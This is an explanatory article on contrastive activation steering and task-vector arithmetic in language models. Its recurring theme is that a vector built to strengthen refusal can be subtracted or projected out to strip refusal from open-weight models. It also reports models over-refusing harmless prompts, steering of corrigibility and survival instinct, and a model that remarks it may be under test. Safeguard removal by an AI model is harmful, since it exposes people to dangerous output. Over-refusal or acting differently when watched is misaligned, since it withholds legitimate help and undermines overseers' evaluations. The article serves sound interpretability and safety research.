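# Contrastive steering of language models and the dual-use problem of removing safety behaviour

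## What is contrastive steering, and which safety behaviours does it touch?

Contrastive steering is a family of methods for changing a language model's behaviour. A researcher collects examples of the model showing a behaviour and matching examples of the opposite, measures how the model's internal numbers differ between the two groups, and then uses that difference to shift those numbers towards or away from the behaviour. The behaviour may be harmless, such as a formal tone, or it may be one that developers train into a model for safety, especially refusing dangerous requests.

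### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model is a large calculation that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The numbers in that calculation that training sets are the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a weight as the strength of one connection between two nodes of a neural network. During training, the model makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This is repeated over billions or trillions of examples. After training, the weights stay the same regardless of who uses the model or what they ask it.

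Activations are the numbers a model computes on its way from a particular text to a prediction. Questions about the weather and about tax law run through the same weights but produce different activations. In a transformer, the design behind most leading models, the calculation passes through a stack of layers. For each token of the text, each layer passes the next a long list of numbers, a vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in, so the stream is the sum of the layers' outputs, as *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) describes it. This makes the stream a convenient place to intervene. If someone adds an extra vector halfway up the stack, the remaining layers process the altered total as they would any other, and the change carries through to the words the model produces.

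### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build a chat model in two stages. The first, pre-training, uses an enormous amount of text to produce a base model, which has broad knowledge but mostly just continues whatever text it gets. The second stage includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset consists of prompts with example answers, and training adjusts the weights until the model gives similar answers. Reinforcement learning instead uses rewards to make high-scoring replies more likely and the rest less likely.

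To teach refusal, the developer adds harmful requests to the training examples, each paired with an answer that declines to help. A refusal is a reply in which the model does not do what the user asked, usually with a stock apology and sometimes with a reason. Teaching a model to refuse takes little data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that about 5% of the training examples is often enough to produce safe replies to some 95% of toxic prompts. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned a base version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests with refusals. The resulting model complied with about 2% of the harmful requests in their tests. Full-scale training uses far more data. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) count roughly 111,000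 safety prompts out of 939,000 in the fine-tuning data of Tülu 3, a model whose developers published what they trained it on.

But Kim and Kim's model also answered only about 40% of harmless requests that were worded like harmful ones. Asked how to blow up a balloon, it apologised and recommended caution when handling balloons. Refusing harmless requests like this is called over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes it to the large amount of innocent wording in harmful training requests, which the model learns to treat as a cue to refuse, along with the harmful wording. Kim and Kim's own experiment is consistent with this. When they cut the stock apology from the training replies and kept only the explanation of what was wrong with the request, the share of harmless look-alikes that the model answered rose to 71% on one test and 60% on another. Compliance with harmful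 requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on the other.

Researchers measure the opposite failure by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The name comes from research on jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, but the rate applies to any method that weakens refusal, including steering. It is less reliable than it looks. Another language model usually judges the answers, and Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found that two such judges agreed well about over-refusal but much less well about which answers were harmful. An answer can also count as a success without being correct or useful to the person asking.

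Across the 21 models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the rate of producing unsafe content for harmful ones, so the models that refused more were not reliably safer. On one benchmark, a Llama model refused 11% of harmless prompts and produced unsafe content for 0.3% of harmful ones, while a small DeepSeek model refused 0.26% and produced unsafe content for nearly 30%. Airavata, a model for Indian languages, did badly on both, at 41% and 12%, and a Qwen model stayed under 1% on each. These are small or older models, and the problem has shrunk in frontier models. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal for its 2026 models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on prompts that bear on its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. Still, the spread across the tested models suggests that many models refuse the wrong prompts, which is a large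 part of why people want a way to adjust refusal after training.

### The contrast set

Suppose someone wants a model to write more formally. They put together a contrast set, which consists of two groups of examples, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite. If the question is when the library opens, the formal reply might be "The library opens at nine o'clock. Please contact the front desk should you require further assistance." The informal one might be "It opens at 9, just ask at the desk if you're stuck!" Contractions, abbreviations and short words are the usual marks of informal writing, according to *A Review of Text Style Transfer using Deep Learning* (2021). A few hundred such pairs, each answering a different question, would make a reasonable set.

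The researcher runs the model over all the formal replies, records the activations at some layer and averages them, then does the same for the informal replies. Subtracting the informal average from the formal one gives a steering vector. Adding a positive multiple of this vector to the residual stream while the model writes makes the prose more formal. The coefficient, the signed number that multiplies the vector, sets the strength and direction of the change.

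The informal replies are needed because the average over formal replies contains everything those replies have in common, such as being in English and answering questions, as well as formality. Activations in language models also share a large offset from zero, which is unrelated to any particular text and can swamp the part that matters. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) averaged a model's activations over fantasy stories, science fiction stories and sports stories, and looked up which words each average matched most closely. All three matched the same five: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After they subtracted the average for ordinary text, the fantasy vector matched "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports vector matched "victorious" and "cheering". The subtraction also improved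 steering on six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, where accuracy was 45.7% with the corrected vector and 29.2% without the correction.

This kind of steering needs some comparison, but not necessarily with an opposite; Jorgensen and colleagues subtracted a general average. The advantage of an opposite is that the two texts in a pair can match closely. If both replies are about the library, the subtraction cancels that topic too. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) matched their pairs about as closely as possible. Both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter that follows it.

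However, comparing the two groups removes only what they share. If every formal reply is also longer than its partner, the vector will include length as well as formality, and the model will presumably become wordier as well as stiffer. A single pair is worse because it carries the particular words and meanings of its own example, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out. This is why researchers use hundreds of pairs, but even then the choice of examples matters a good deal. Bodin and colleagues used the same procedure to build refusal vectors from seven different collections, and scored each vector from 0 to 1 on how often it could switch a model's response, counting both directions equally. On one model, the scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.99.

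Steering directions can also come from sources other than contrast sets. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) describes steering formality in nine languages with features that a separate algorithm picked out of the model's activations. Negative coefficients made the text more formal and positive ones made it more casual, and about 90% of the outputs stayed in the right language. Most of the field still relies on contrasts, though, and *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) calls contrastive pairs standard practice but counts the dependence on them as a limitation.

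### Activations or weights, and who can reach them

A contrast can act on a model in two places. The first is the activations, during a run. The weights stay frozen, as *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) stresses in its definition of the method, so the model returns to its original behaviour when the steering is switched off.

The second place is the weights, where a change persists in every later run and every later copy of the model. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) explains that some interventions on activations have an equivalent that a researcher can write into the weights once, with no extra computation when the model runs. A researcher can also compare weights instead of activations from the start, by fine-tuning two copies of a model towards opposite behaviours and subtracting one copy's weights from the other's. The result is closely related to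 the task vector, which is a fine-tuned model's weights minus the weights it started from.

Either route requires access to the inside of the model, and who has that access depends on how the developer released it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from open source because most open-weight releases omit the training data and the code that produced the model. Anyone with the weights can edit them, and can read and change every activation. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. Users exchange text with it through an app or an API, the interface other software uses to send requests, and have no access to the residual stream. Providers do have that access, and they use it to steer their models. Hua recounts on the Alignment Forum that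 Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, partly with contrastive pairs, to reduce how often it remarked that it might be in a test. For Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed measures that make the model less effective at helping to develop frontier AI, in a system card passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Data Science Dojo, a secondary source, lists steering vectors among these measures.

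Outsiders can't steer a hosted model, but they can sometimes weaken its refusals by other methods. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data, which changes its behaviour without exposing the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning compromised the safety training of both OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open-weight Llama 2. The provider of a hosted model can still patch or withdraw it afterwards, while the developer of an open-weight model, as Tse and colleagues note, can neither recall the release nor see what people do with it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag between advanced open-weight models and the proprietary frontier at only several months.

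### The behaviours within reach

Panickssery and colleagues steered seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat, which still cover the field fairly well. They are refusal; hallucination, or stating invented facts; sycophancy, or agreeing with users to please them; corrigibility, or accepting correction and modification by developers; survival instinct, or a preference for continuing to exist; myopic reward, or a preference for small gains now over larger ones later; and readiness to coordinate with other AI systems. One corrigibility question is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. On 50 corrigibility questions, the larger of their two models gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the corrigibility vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. In their sycophancy example, a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal.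 The model calls this a great idea when the sycophancy vector is added, but brings up sugar and a balanced diet when it is subtracted.

In later work, Anthropic steered open models towards an "evil" persona, politeness, humour and apathy, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Refusal may be more than one behaviour. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) compared the refusals that come from safety training with those of a model instructed to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fusion. In the two small models they tested, a single direction was enough to control the refusals from safety training, but even five directions together did not reliably control the instructed ones.

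The dual-use problem mainly concerns refusal. A developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests more firmly can build a contrast set of refusals and compliant replies, compute the difference and add it. Someone who wants the model to stop refusing can use the same contrast set and subtract the difference instead. Cheng and colleagues describe steering refusal in both directions, making a model refuse harmless prompts or answer harmful ones. Either person can do this to an open-weight model without asking anyone, and a paper that fully explains how to strengthen refusal also explains most of how to remove it.

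## How can one steering vector both add and remove a behaviour?

A steering vector comes from a subtraction, so subtracting in the other order reverses the sign of every number in it. For the formality vector, this gives a vector for informality. The arithmetic is simple, but it is less obvious why a network with billions of weights should respond to the reversed vector with the opposite behaviour, and it does so only within limits.

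### The difference of means

Let h be the residual-stream vector at one layer, for one token. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be its averages over the positive and negative halves of the contrast set. In symbols, the steering vector is

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Activation addition then replaces h, while the model runs, with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the coefficient. Real residual streams are long (1,600 numbers per token in GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model), but two coordinates are enough to show what happens. Suppose the formal replies average (3, 1) and the informal ones average (1, 1). Then v = (2, 0). The second coordinate stands for something the two groups share, so it drops out. A coefficient of +1 moves any activation two units to the right, and −1 moves it two units to the left.

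Swapping the halves of the contrast set gives μ₋ − μ₊ = −v, or (−2, 0). Adding this vector with a coefficient of 1 has the same effect as adding the original with a coefficient of −1. So anyone who has built the formality vector also has the informality vector, without further data or computation.

The numbers in a steering vector also don't show which direction is the good one. This is clearest in methods that start without labels. *Representation Engineering* (2023) mostly finds its directions with principal component analysis, which picks out the line along which a set of vectors varies most but doesn't establish which end is which. To find a truthfulness direction this way, the researchers needed a few labelled examples (25 in one test, five in another) to settle the sign and choose the layer.

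The coefficient has no fixed unit, so coefficients from different papers are not comparable. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), each vector keeps the length the subtraction gave it, so a coefficient of 1 is a bigger push for some concepts than for others. Bodin and colleagues rescale their vectors to length one, which makes the coefficient equal to the distance moved. In the formality example, the rescaled vector would be (1, 0), and a coefficient of 2 would do what 1 did before.

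### Why the behaviour follows the sign

Suppose the later layers settle how formal the next words will be by taking a weighted sum of the coordinates of h. Write the weights as w and the sum as w·h, and call it the readout. After steering, the readout is

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

Adding αv to the activation h changes the score w·h by α(w·v). This change does not depend on h, so it is the same for every text. It doubles when α doubles and reverses direction when α changes sign. If w·v is zero, the vector has no effect on the behaviour at any strength.

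The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns the readout into a probability. It maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps 0 to 0.5. Let the chance of a formal reply be σ(first coordinate − 2), where 2 is halfway between the formal and informal averages. A model at (2, 1) then has a 0.50 chance of replying formally. With α = +1 it moves to (4, 1), and the chance rises by 0.38 to σ(2) = 0.88. With α = −1 it moves to (0, 1), and the chance falls by the same amount to σ(−2) = 0.12.

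Whether real models work like this depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the widely held idea that models store high-level concepts as directions in activation space. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if the hypothesis holds, steering should add a constant to the log-odds of a behaviour, which is the logarithm of the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Plotting probability against the coefficient should then give the logistic curve. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with yes-or-no questions about whether a given statement was something the model would say, using personas such as narcissism. The answers followed the curve for both positive and negative coefficients. They also fitted a formula to part of the data, taking into account the number of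 persona examples in the prompt, and it predicted the rest with a correlation of 0.98. Another small model, Phi-4-mini, showed no clear response to steering. They could not say whether that model represents the concepts differently or their vectors failed to capture them.

The size of the effect depends on w·v, and so on how closely the difference of means aligns with the direction the model uses. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) provide evidence on this from positive and negative film reviews. In GPT-2 small, they computed the difference of means and also trained a logistic classifier to distinguish positive from negative adjectives. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical. Because the model may not use the same direction as the classifier, they also took pairs of texts with opposite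 sentiment in a larger model and exchanged only the part of the activation that lay along the direction. With the difference of means, this reversed the model's classification for 82% of simple template reviews but only 17% of phrases from real reviews. A direction trained specifically to reverse the classification did so for 54% of the real phrases. The difference of means therefore seems to be a usable estimate of the direction the model uses, though not the best one available.

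Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) tested steering in both directions in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They subtracted a model's activations on the word "Hate" from its activations on "Love", and used the resulting vector to try to make models continue film reviews with the opposite view. With Llama 3, the share of positive reviews that turned negative rose from 14% to 27%, and the share of negative reviews that turned positive rose from 42% to 67%. With OPT, an older model, the shares rose from 18% to 43% and from 45% to 56%. Steering therefore worked in both directions in both models, but the increase was larger towards positive in Llama 3 and towards negative in OPT. Steering also made the text between 1.5 and 3 times less fluent on the measure they used.

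### The ceiling effect

If the formality model instead starts at (4, 1), it already writes formally 88% of the time. The same two pushes move it to (6, 1) and (2, 1), where the chance of a formal reply is 98% and 50% respectively. Pushing up therefore adds 10 percentage points, while pushing down removes 38. On the log-odds scale, each push still moves the model by exactly 2, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 7.4. But a probability can't exceed 1, so near the top of the curve even a large increase in the odds raises the probability only slightly.

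Experiments that change the starting score show the same pattern. Panickssery and colleagues repeated their steering tests after adding a system prompt (a standing instruction) that told the model to show the behaviour. In the corrigibility test described earlier, which had no such instruction, the score started at 0.57, and steering raised it by 0.26 or lowered it by 0.12. With the instruction, the score started at 0.79, and the same vector raised it by 0.14 or lowered it by 0.25. The results for preferring immediate rewards were similar. Without the instruction, the score started at 0.49, and steering raised it by 0.17 or lowered it by 0.05. With the instruction, it started at 0.81, and steering raised it by 0.13 or lowered it by 0.33.

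The logistic curve explains only part of this. In log-odds, the upward push on corrigibility is about 1.3 both with and without the instruction, as a constant shift requires. The downward push varies, from roughly 0.5 without the instruction to 1.2 with it. This check is rough because the scores are averages over 50 questions that start at different points on the curve, but a gap of that size suggests that the ceiling is not the only cause.

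Examples in the prompt can have the same effect as an instruction. Bigelow and colleagues found that each additional example of a persona raises the log-odds of the model giving the persona's answer, and that steering adds to or subtracts from those log-odds. After enough examples, the model gave the persona's answer nearly every time, whichever direction they steered within the range they tested.

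Developers train chat models to refuse almost every plainly harmful request, so the refusal rate on these requests starts near the ceiling. Steering can lower it much further than it can raise it. An experiment that reports only percentages can therefore make refusal look much easier to remove than to reinforce, even if the vector moves the model equally far in both directions.

### Where the straight-line account fails

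A real readout is not a simple weighted sum, because every layer after the steered one bends the signal. For small pushes this hardly matters. Any smooth response f can be written as

f(h + αv) = f(h) + α(g·v) + α²c + …

where g is the slope of f at h, and c measures how much f curves along v. When α is small the middle term dominates, and it reverses with α. So some sign symmetry follows from calculus alone, with no assumption about how models store concepts. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, rely on this. They trained a correction to steering vectors using small positive and negative coefficients, because in that range the model's response is roughly proportional to the coefficient.

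The formula also shows how the symmetry can fail. The slope g depends on h, and therefore on the text. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the effect of a fixed vector varies with the activation it is added to and with how later layers transform the result. For some prompts g·v may be negative, so adding the vector weakens the behaviour it was meant to strengthen. Bodin and colleagues cite earlier reports of such cases, known as anti-steering.

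The other weak point is the term in α², which has the same sign whether α is positive or negative. If it is large enough, adding and subtracting the vector move the behaviour in the same direction. Something like this happened with sycophancy in the larger of the two Llama 2 models that Panickssery and colleagues tested. On multiple-choice questions, the unsteered model scored 0.63. Subtracting the vector lowered the score to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the score, to 0.60. A large α² term would produce this result, but so would a vector that captured something other than sycophancy.

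Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, studied the effect of increasing the coefficient. They proved their results for a simplified model and then checked them on eleven real ones, with twelve concepts including joy, humour and mathematics. The probability that a concept appeared in the output mostly followed an S-curve, as expected. In some cases it deviated from the curve because the most likely next token had become a dash or a full stop.

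Changing the sign of the coefficient reverses the behaviour, but it doesn't turn the damage to the model's general performance into an improvement. Near zero, the model's error in predicting ordinary text grew with the square of the coefficient, so steering towards joy and steering away from it both make the model slightly worse overall.

Very large coefficients break the method. Transformers repeatedly rescale the residual stream to a standard size, so as αv grows, everything else in the stream shrinks relative to it, until only the direction of αv is left. The output then depends on v and the sign of α rather than on the prompt, and a few words take most of the probability. With a joy vector, these words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". A formality vector pushed that far would presumably produce the same few stiff words for any prompt.

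### Projection

Projection uses the same contrast in another way. Divide v by its length to get a vector r of length one, which in the example is (1, 0). The number r·h measures how far the activation lies along r, and projection subtracts exactly that much:

h′ = h − r(r·h)

Projection deletes the part of the activation along the line through r, regardless of which end we label formal. Replacing r with −r changes nothing, because r appears twice in the formula and the two minus signs cancel. Projection also has no coefficient to reverse.

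In the example, projection sets the first coordinate to 0, so activations at (4, 1) and (2, 1) both end at (0, 1). The first moves four units and the second moves two. Addition moves both by the same amount, so they end at different points.

| Starting activation | Unsteered | Addition, α = +1 | Addition, α = −1 | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| (4, 1) | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

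*Chance of a formal reply in the worked example.*

If projection only removed formality, the value in the last column would be higher than 0.12. An average informal reply sits at (1, 1), where the chance of formality is σ(−1) = 0.27, so projection has made the model less formal than the average informal example. This happens because zero has no special meaning on this scale, as Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*. Typical activations lie far from zero, and most behaviours are typically present to some degree.

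Suppose every activation in the example were four units further left, so that the formal average was (−1, 1), the informal average (−3, 1) and the halfway point −2. The steering vector would still be (2, 0), and addition would work as before. But projection would raise the first coordinate to 0, where the chance of a formal reply is σ(2) = 0.88, which is higher than at the formal average. So projection reliably removes the direction, but it removes the behaviour only when zero is on the side of the halfway point where the behaviour is weak.

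Marshall and colleagues correct for this by combining the two operations. They delete the part along r, put back the amount found in the average negative example, and then add a multiple of v:

h′ = h − r(r·h) + r(r·μ₋) + αv

In the original example, α = 0 now puts every reply at the informal average, with a 0.27 chance of being formal, and α = 1 puts every reply at the formal average, with a 0.73 chance, regardless of where the text started. Ordinary addition keeps only the first and last terms of this formula, and ordinary projection keeps the first two. In tests on refusal in ten models, the combined method gave steadier control than addition alone. It also kept a recurrent, non-transformer model writing coherently, whereas projection had made it produce gibberish.

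*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* describes a version of projection that multiplies the part along r by a chosen factor, which can shrink, remove or amplify a behaviour. Doubling that part takes (2, 1) to (4, 1), the same result as adding v. But it leaves (0, 1) unchanged, because the part along r is zero. Amplification therefore can't create a feature that the activation lacks, whereas addition can. It can still have a strong effect when the feature is present. Amplifying a brevity direction by editing the weights of five models cut their average answer to requests for a brief summary from 107.8 tokens to 60.7.

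### Two meanings of symmetry

Researchers may mean either of two things when they call steering symmetric, and the two are easy to confuse because both start from the same contrast set.

One way is through sign symmetry, where the same operation promotes a behaviour with a positive coefficient and suppresses it with a negative one. Activation addition is exactly symmetric in its arithmetic but only approximately symmetric in its effect on behaviour. Projection lacks this symmetry because it has no sign to reverse.

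The other symmetry is that the same direction can be added to install a behaviour or projected out to delete it. Tigges and colleagues found both kinds of symmetry with sentiment. They started from an enthusiastic film review and added larger and larger negative multiples of their sentiment direction. The continuations became steadily more negative and stayed fairly coherent. When they instead deleted the direction from a model that was classifying reviews, the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance.

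If adding a direction produces a behaviour, the direction is enough to cause it, whereas if deleting the direction destroys the behaviour, the model needed it. *Representation Engineering* lists separate tests for these claims. A termination test removes a direction and checks for a loss. A recovery test removes the whole concept, then restores only the direction and checks whether the behaviour returns. A direction could pass one test and fail the other. For example, if the model has a second route to formality, deleting the first direction might change very little, even though adding it works well.

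Publishing a steering vector raises a dual-use problem because it gives readers two ways to remove the behaviour. They can subtract the vector from the model's activations, or they can divide it by its length to get a direction and project that direction out of the activations. A technique that prevented negative coefficients would block subtraction, but projection would still be available.

### From word arithmetic to current methods

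Arithmetic on a network's internal vectors predates chatbots. In 2013 researchers found that they could solve analogies by adding and subtracting word vectors, which are lists of numbers that each represent a single word. For example, the vector for "king" minus the one for "queen" roughly equalled "man" minus "woman". A few years later, others added smiles to generated images by moving along a direction in an image model. Early attempts to steer text this way needed extra training or search. A 2020 method used a separate classifier for each attribute, and a 2022 method ran an optimisation for every new steering vector.

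Turner and colleagues dropped both steps in August 2023. Their method, activation addition, needed only two short prompts, a subtraction and a coefficient. With the love-minus-hate vector, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". With a wedding vector, over 90% of outputs mentioned weddings, against about 2% without it. Adding the activations for "Love" without subtracting those for "Hate" had no useful effect, and neither did a vector meant to make the model shout after the word "goose". They also warned that the technique "can easily be misused", and gave vectors for anger and conspiracy theories as examples.

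*Representation Engineering* followed in October and presented both addition and projection as ways to control a model. It also tested computing a new contrast for each input by running the same text under two opposing instructions. This controlled models much better than a fixed vector, but each answer took more computation. In December, Panickssery and colleagues published contrastive activation addition, which averages over hundreds of pairs instead of using one. They also added the vector at every token after the prompt, whereas the earlier method added it only at the start. Projection became prominent in 2024, when Arditi and colleagues used it on refusal.

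The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) divides the work into finding how a model represents a concept and then changing that representation, through either the activations or the weights. Newer variants differ mainly in what they change and how. Some act on individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Others learn the vector by training instead of computing it from averages. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations instead of adding to them. The plain difference of means is still in use. Bodin and colleagues (2026) keep both the subtraction and the signed coefficient, and change only the examples, which they take from the model's own fine-tuning data.

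## How does the same idea work on a model's weights?

Subtraction works on weights as well as on activations. A model's weights are a long list of numbers, and two models of the same design have lists of the same length, so a researcher can subtract one list from the other entry by entry. The result is a direction in weight space, and moving a model's weights along it changes how the model responds to every prompt.

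### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, worked out the basic version. Let θ₀ be the weights of a starting model and θ₁ its weights after fine-tuning on some task. The task vector is

τ = θ₁ − θ₀

and the edited model has the weights

θ′ = θ₀ + ατ

With α = 1 this is the fine-tuned model, and with α = 0.5 it is halfway between the starting point and the fine-tuned model. A negative α moves the weights from the starting point in the opposite direction. Task vectors can also be added together. When Ilharco and colleagues added the vectors for two image-recognition tasks, the combined model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of models fine-tuned separately on each task. When they added the vectors for all eight of their tasks, it kept 91.2%.

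Their experiment on toxic text used negation. To make GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, less toxic, they first made it more toxic by fine-tuning it on online comments with high toxicity scores. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, choosing the coefficient on separate data. They used a classifier to rate the toxicity of a thousand outputs from each version. To check for side effects, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting the text.

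| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0% | over 10 billion |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |

*Results from Ilharco and colleagues.*

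Subtraction did better on both measures than training on clean comments. Training the model to predict toxic comments badly removed the toxicity, but only by wrecking the model. The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size. The experiment also shows the dual-use problem in its earliest form, because the same vector that cut toxic outputs to 0.8% when subtracted gives the model with 57% toxic outputs when added.

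### Why the models need a common ancestor

Weight arithmetic makes sense only between models that started from the same weights. Song and Zheng (2026) explain why in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. Each layer of a network contains many internal units, and swapping two of them, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer with n units therefore has n! equivalent orderings, or about 3.6 million for ten units. Two models trained separately will end up with different orderings, so subtracting their weights compares unrelated units. Fine-tuned copies of one model keep its ordering, so their units still correspond.

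Fine-tuning moves weights only slightly, so fine-tuned copies of a model also stay close together, which limits the damage from mixing them. If two copies have weights θ₁ and θ₂, the error of the model with their averaged weights exceeds the average of their errors by at most (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where L bounds how sharply the error surface curves. This assumes that training has nearly converged for both.

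A published weight difference is therefore directly useful only to people who have the same starting model or a close relative. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, tested this on image models. They copied weight changes unchanged between models with the same architecture but different training, and accuracy on the new tasks stayed at about 56.7%. They got around this by measuring how fine-tuning shifted the match between images and captions in one model, then computing an edit that would produce similar shifts in another. Negating a task this way lowered accuracy on it by 35.2 percentage points and accuracy on CIFAR-100, an unrelated image test, by 4.5 points. The method needs images and captions, so it does not apply directly to a chat model. Park and Cho note that making capabilities easier to move between models also makes undesirable ones easier to move.

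### Where negation stops being selective

Ilharco and colleagues reported that negation did little harm on other tasks. In their largest image model, average accuracy on the eight tasks they wanted to remove fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general image test, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. Later researchers also found that negation lowered accuracy on the target tasks, but they found more collateral damage. When Park and Cho repeated plain weight negation at a fixed strength of 1, accuracy fell by 30.1 points on the target tasks and 1.6 points on ImageNet. It also fell by 13.4 points on CIFAR-100, so testing only on ImageNet would have missed most of the collateral damage.

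Their own method also had a limit. Up to a strength of 1, performance on the target task fell steeply while performance on the controls stayed nearly flat. Beyond that, performance on all of them fell in parallel. Near complete removal, lowering the target task score by the last eight points also lowered the control score by 25 points.

Two theoretical results describe when negation should remove one task without harming others. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) proves that subtracting one task vector barely affects other tasks if the vectors are nearly at right angles and fine-tuning has changed the weights only a little. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) finds that negation can remove a task that is unrelated or opposed to the one worth keeping, and that this becomes harder as the two tasks become more alike. Negation may therefore struggle to remove over-refusal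 while keeping refusal of dangerous requests, since refusing a dangerous request and refusing a harmless one with similar wording are presumably very similar tasks.

Subtracting one task vector can damage other skills even when the vectors are nearly at right angles. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. It had ten skills, such as opening a drawer, and the average cosine between their task vectors was 0.011. They subtracted each vector in turn and tested all ten skills. For five skills, negation worked roughly as intended: success on the target fell to 15% or less, while the other skills kept 58% of their normal success rate. Three skills resisted removal. For the remaining two, subtraction removed the target skill and nearly all the others.

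They then tuned the coefficient for each of the five removable skills and tested from new starting positions. All five skills stayed at 0% success, while the other skills kept between 4% and 78% of their normal success rate. A coefficient of 1.5 reduced every skill to 0%. Subtracting three or more vectors at once also left the robot unable to do anything, even after they scaled the vectors down.

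The gap between theory and practice probably exists partly because a robot's mistakes change its next camera images, so small errors build up over a task. The theorems concern the error on a fixed set of examples, where this can't happen. A language model's output also becomes part of its input, so errors may build up in long answers too, but a study of robots can't show whether they do.

Subtracting a task vector also does damage because the vector contains more than the behaviour it is named after. A model fine-tuned on toxic comments learns to write comments as well as to be toxic. *Unmerge* (2026) finds this overlap in image classifiers, where a vector trained on the material to be forgotten shares directions with material the model should keep. Methods that subtract the whole vector scored 0.12 to 0.24 below the best alternative on a combined measure of forgetting and retention. Researchers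 have tried to isolate the unwanted behaviour before subtracting it. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2023) trains a deliberately bad "anti-expert" and extracts its deficient part for subtraction. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) removes from a toxicity vector whatever it shares with other task vectors, and control tasks suffer less when it uses more vectors for comparison.

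### The contrastive weight difference

A researcher can remove the shared part more simply by fine-tuning two copies of the model towards opposite behaviours and contrasting them with each other, rather than comparing one fine-tuned model with its starting point.

Suppose one copy learns from formal replies and the other from informal replies to the same questions. Both also pick up whatever the two sets of replies have in common, such as their length and layout. Call the shared change s, and call the change towards formality b. Then

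θ₊ = θ₀ + s + b

θ₋ = θ₀ + s − b

θ₊ − θ₋ = 2b

Subtracting the informal copy's weights from the formal copy's cancels both θ₀ and s. For example, let θ₀ = (1, 1), s = (0, 0.4) and b = (0.3, 0). The formal copy ends at (1.3, 1.4) and the informal copy at (0.7, 1.4). Their difference is (0.6, 0), which contains only the formality change. The formal copy's task vector is (0.3, 0.4), which also contains s, and s is larger than the formality change b.

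The distinction between the contrast and the task vector matters most when someone subtracts one of them from the starting model. Subtracting half the contrast gives (0.7, 1), which is less formal and otherwise unchanged. Subtracting the task vector gives (0.7, 0.6), which is equally informal, but the second coordinate is lower than in the starting model, so the model may have lost something unrelated to formality.

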